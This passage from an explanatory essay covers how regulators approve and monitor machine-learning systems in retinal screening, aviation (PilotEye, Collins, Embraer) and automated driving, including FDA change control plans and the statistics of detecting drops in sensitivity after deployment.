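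The team changed the rules so that a specialist would review ungradable images before patients had to travel. In a later prospective study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics, Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) measured a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4% for sight-threatening disease (*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*). The system could therefore work well in ordinary clinics, but its developers had to study the clinics as well as the network.

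### PilotEye's five years of certification

Aviation has no approved vision system with comparable published results. PilotEye has probably come closest. It uses cameras and neural networks to find other aircraft, including gliders and drones that don't broadcast their position. Daedalean supplied the networks, and the US manufacturer Avidyne contributed avionics experience. According to Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*, Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft design. EASA was to validate the result at the same time.

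Four months later, EASA published *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition, which is a set of extra requirements for a feature that existing rules don't cover. It applies to rules for small aircraft and relies on the agency's first guidance on machine learning. *The AI co-pilots set to feature on general aviation aircraft first* (Hughes, 2023) reported that Avidyne hoped for approval in 2023. By June 2025, the date had moved to the end of that year. AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025) reported that the system was to meet Level C and had completed two of four audits, after several week-long visits from both regulators.

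These four audits normally cover planning, development, verification and the final state of the product. PilotEye had therefore passed the audits of its plans and development records, but had not yet undergone the third, which concentrates on test results. That audit was due to start in summer 2025, according to *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA. The article gives no figure for how many aircraft the system misses.

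The defence and drone manufacturer Destinus (2026) completed its purchase of Daedalean in January and said that work on civil aviation would continue. No approval appears to have been announced by early December 2026, five years after the application. Daedalean's chief executive told Scerri, of *Vertical* magazine, in 2025 that the company had developed a certification method with both regulators. Even if that is true, agreeing on a method is only the first step towards approval.

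Daedalean has also worked on visual landing guidance, a system much like the runway detector. In 2022 the FAA published a report on flight tests of this system. According to Daedalean, the project examined whether the W-shaped process could satisfy the FAA's intentions for future policy, and whether a camera could back up other navigation. It was a research project, so the FAA did not approve the system as part of it.

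### A cruise-level adviser and a runway alert

Simpler networks have got further. Collins Aerospace proposed a small network that recommends cruising altitudes, to replace an algorithm that needed much more computation. The company "started small," as a Collins speaker put it in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, choosing a function where mistakes would matter little because the pilot can ignore the advice.

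Collins gave the FAA a paper describing the network, the conditions it was meant for, its training data and its test results. The two then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper, its usual document for settling a new certification question. The agreement applies to several of the FAA's standards for aircraft equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude that the project shows machine learning can be certified under existing processes, but they report only an agreement on what evidence would be enough, not the approval of a product.

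The adviser also avoids most of the problems of a vision system. Engineers can check the network against an existing source of answers, the older algorithm, as with the collision-avoidance tables. No comparable source exists for runway corners.

The first approved product is an Embraer system that warns pilots if they may run off the end of the runway. In December 2025 Brazil's civil aviation authority, ANAC, issued a special condition for AI in aircraft when it approved the system. The system uses multi-layer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network, with frozen parameters. It only gives warnings and can't move the aircraft's controls. According to ANAC, the networks calculate quickly and accurately and need little memory.

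EASA approved Embraer's runway overrun alert for the E2 family of airliners in July 2026 (Donald, 2026, *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer's E2 Airliner by EASA*). The system calculates in real time whether the aircraft can stop on the runway, both before and after touchdown. It probably uses the neural networks that ANAC described, although ANAC's announcement doesn't name the aircraft model and Embraer's statement, in Asian Aviation's *Embraer E2 jets win EASA certification for ROAAS safety tech* (2026), mentions "Embraer-developed algorithms" but not neural networks. *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* (Dubois) had named runway overrun alerts as a likely first AI application, with traffic detection to follow. If the E2 system does use those networks, both Brazil and the EU have approved an airliner system that contains neural networks, but it works on numbers such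 as speed and position and doesn't use a camera.

### How regulators approve automated driving

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, requires a car to pass three kinds of assessment. An approval authority, or a technical service working for it, first audits the manufacturer's safety management and its analysis of what could go wrong. The car then performs set manoeuvres on a test track and finally drives in real traffic. Germany approved the first system under the regulation, from Mercedes-Benz, in December 2021. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars and need no federal approval before selling them.

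Some of the regulation's requirements are precise enough for a pass or fail. When another car cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact, measured as the other car enters the lane, is greater than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

Here v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term is the warning needed to lose that speed by braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the second allows for the delay before the brakes take full effect. With a difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of 12 metres. The requirement applies only if the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds, so that a system isn't required to do the impossible.

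The requirement applies to the whole car, so an engineer can test it without understanding the network. But a track test uses only a few vehicles in a few positions, and a car that brakes correctly for them may still fail to recognise an overturned lorry. The road test adds variety but little statistical evidence. An eight-hour day at 80 kilometres an hour covers about 400 miles, while RAND calculated that 275 million miles without a death were needed. Most of the confidence therefore has to come from the audit, in which assessors judge the manufacturer's own analysis, simulations and test records.

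Regulation 157 doesn't cover robotaxis in cities. Since 2022, the EU has had separate rules for approving limited numbers of fully automated vehicles, using a similar mix of audits and tests. UN negotiators have drafted a broader regulation for automated driving, based on a safety case, an audit of safety management, and monitoring of vehicles in use. They scheduled a vote for June 2026. New UN regulations usually take six months or more to take effect after adoption, so this one is unlikely to apply before early 2027.

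### A new camera, a retrained network or different patients

All of this evidence applies to one version of a system in one setting. The FDA authorised IDx-DR for use with a particular camera, the Topcon NW400. If a clinic connected a different camera, the frozen network's parameter file and hash would be unchanged, but the pictures might have different colours or a narrower view. The trial's 87% would then no longer measure the performance of the system the clinic was using. The most direct remedy is to photograph the same patients with both cameras and compare the network's answers, much as the runway developer would compare simulated and real views.

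Retraining changes the network but not the pictures, so the developer needs new test results. The developer also needs to compare the new version with the old one case by case, as after converting the network for an aircraft's computer.

A developer may not notice when the patients change, because the camera and the network stay the same. In the IDx-DR trial, 24% of the analysed patients had the disease, and so did 73% of those the system referred. In a clinic where 8% of patients have the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean that only 42% of referrals are correct. Specialists would then spend most of their time on healthy eyes, even though the device was working as approved. Sensitivity can also fall, for example if more patients are elderly and have cataracts that blur the photographs.

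PilotEye may face the first kind of change. Its performance declines in poor visibility, and Daedalean is working on adding sensors such as infrared cameras, according to AOPA. A network trained on daylight images of gliders has not learned to recognize them in infrared, so the existing tests would provide little evidence of how well the infrared version works.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

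Developers of medical AI would need a new FDA submission for many such changes. To reduce the number of submissions, Congress gave the FDA explicit power in 2022 to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the developer describes future changes and how it will test them. FDA guidance from December 2024 sets out what a plan should contain. For a retinal screening system whose developer wants to add a second camera, it would work roughly like this:

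1. **Describe the change.** The developer will retrain the network to accept images from one named camera. The disease, the patients and the purpose stay the same.
2. **Set the protocol.** The developer specifies how it will collect and label the new images, how it will retrain the network, which tests the new version must pass and how it will tell clinics about the update.
3. **Assess the impact.** The developer considers what could go wrong, such as losing accuracy on the original camera, and how the tests would reveal it.
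4. **Get the plan authorised.** The FDA reviews the plan together with the device and can demand stricter tests.
5. **Carry it out.** If the retrained network passes, the developer records the results and releases it without another submission. If it fails, the plan gives no permission to release it.

A plan's value depends mostly on the second step. Suppose the new version passes only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is at least 80%. If it finds 174 of 200 cases, the interval starts at about 82% and it passes. If it finds 44 of 50, its observed sensitivity is slightly higher, but the interval starts at about 76% and it fails. At a clinic where 8% of patients have the disease, finding 200 cases means testing about 2,500 people. The FDA should refuse a plan based only on observed sensitivity, even though it would save the developer a lot of money.

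The plan should also limit the number of attempts, since repeated tests let a weak network pass by luck. Networks whose true sensitivity is exactly 80% would have about a 22% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, each on new patients. The FDA doesn't have to see the results before release, so it may not learn how many attempts there were unless the plan requires a record.

The EU's AI Act applies the same idea more narrowly. High-risk systems that continue to learn in use don't need a new conformity assessment for changes that the developer specified and documented at the first assessment.

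In aviation, by contrast, a change to the frozen network, like a change of onboard computer, requires an impact analysis to determine which evidence still holds. For PilotEye, AOPA says the company would test and validate an update, and a mechanic would install it on the ground. A developer can propose its tests early, but the authority still judges the change when it comes.

This is slower, and it can leave a system with a known weakness in service during the paperwork. I think it is still right for a runway detector, because passengers on a misdirected approach lack the time for another test that patients with a wrong retinal result usually have. A sensible compromise would be for the authority and the developer to agree on the tests in advance, so that the developer knows what to aim for, and for the authority to examine the results before any aircraft flies with the new version.

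### What monitoring can see without labels

An approval can also become out of date even if nobody changes the system. Lenses get dirty, clinics move to brighter rooms and airports repaint their runways. Some signs of this are visible immediately. A clinic can count how many images the system rejects each week, and a jump from 4% to 21% would have revealed the Thai clinics' problem without any diagnoses. Clinics can record average brightness, camera settings and the share of patients referred just as easily.

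Accuracy is much harder to follow because the right answers are missing. When the system refers a patient, a specialist finds out whether the referral was correct, so false alarms come to light within weeks. Missed cases do more harm but can stay hidden for a year or longer, because a patient who is wrongly cleared goes home and isn't checked again until the next yearly test or until their sight gets worse.

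Monitoring the referral rate doesn't reliably reveal a drop in sensitivity. In a clinic that screens 1,000 patients a month, 8% of whom have the disease, a fall in the system's sensitivity from 87% to 75% would lower the share of patients referred only from about 16.7% to 15.7%. Random variation moves that share by about 1.2 percentage points from month to month, so the clinic would need about 11 months of data to be likely to notice the change. Even then, it couldn't tell whether the system was missing more cases or fewer patients had the disease.

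Reports of harm have the same limitation. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found 489 adverse event reports about 36 of 691 devices. The other 655 may be safe, or their mistakes may look like ordinary missed diagnoses that nobody traced to the software.

The reliable remedy is to have specialists check a random sample of the patients the system cleared. This is expensive because most of those patients are healthy. In the same clinic, checking 100 cleared patients a month would find about one missed case before the drop in sensitivity and about two after it, so detecting the drop would take many months. Clinics could pool their samples if they used the same camera and software version.

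For aircraft, which labels developers can get depends on what the system is meant to detect. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA, in its guidance, asks for recorded data so that developers can monitor safety in use and investigate accidents. After a landing, the developer of the runway detector could use the aircraft's other instruments to work out its position at each moment, and compare that with the position from the camera. This would provide labels within hours for most flights, but not for those on which satellite navigation had failed. PilotEye's developers could check its detections against aircraft that broadcast their position. But if a glider doesn't broadcast, and neither the camera nor the pilot detects it, nothing in the data would show that the system missed it.
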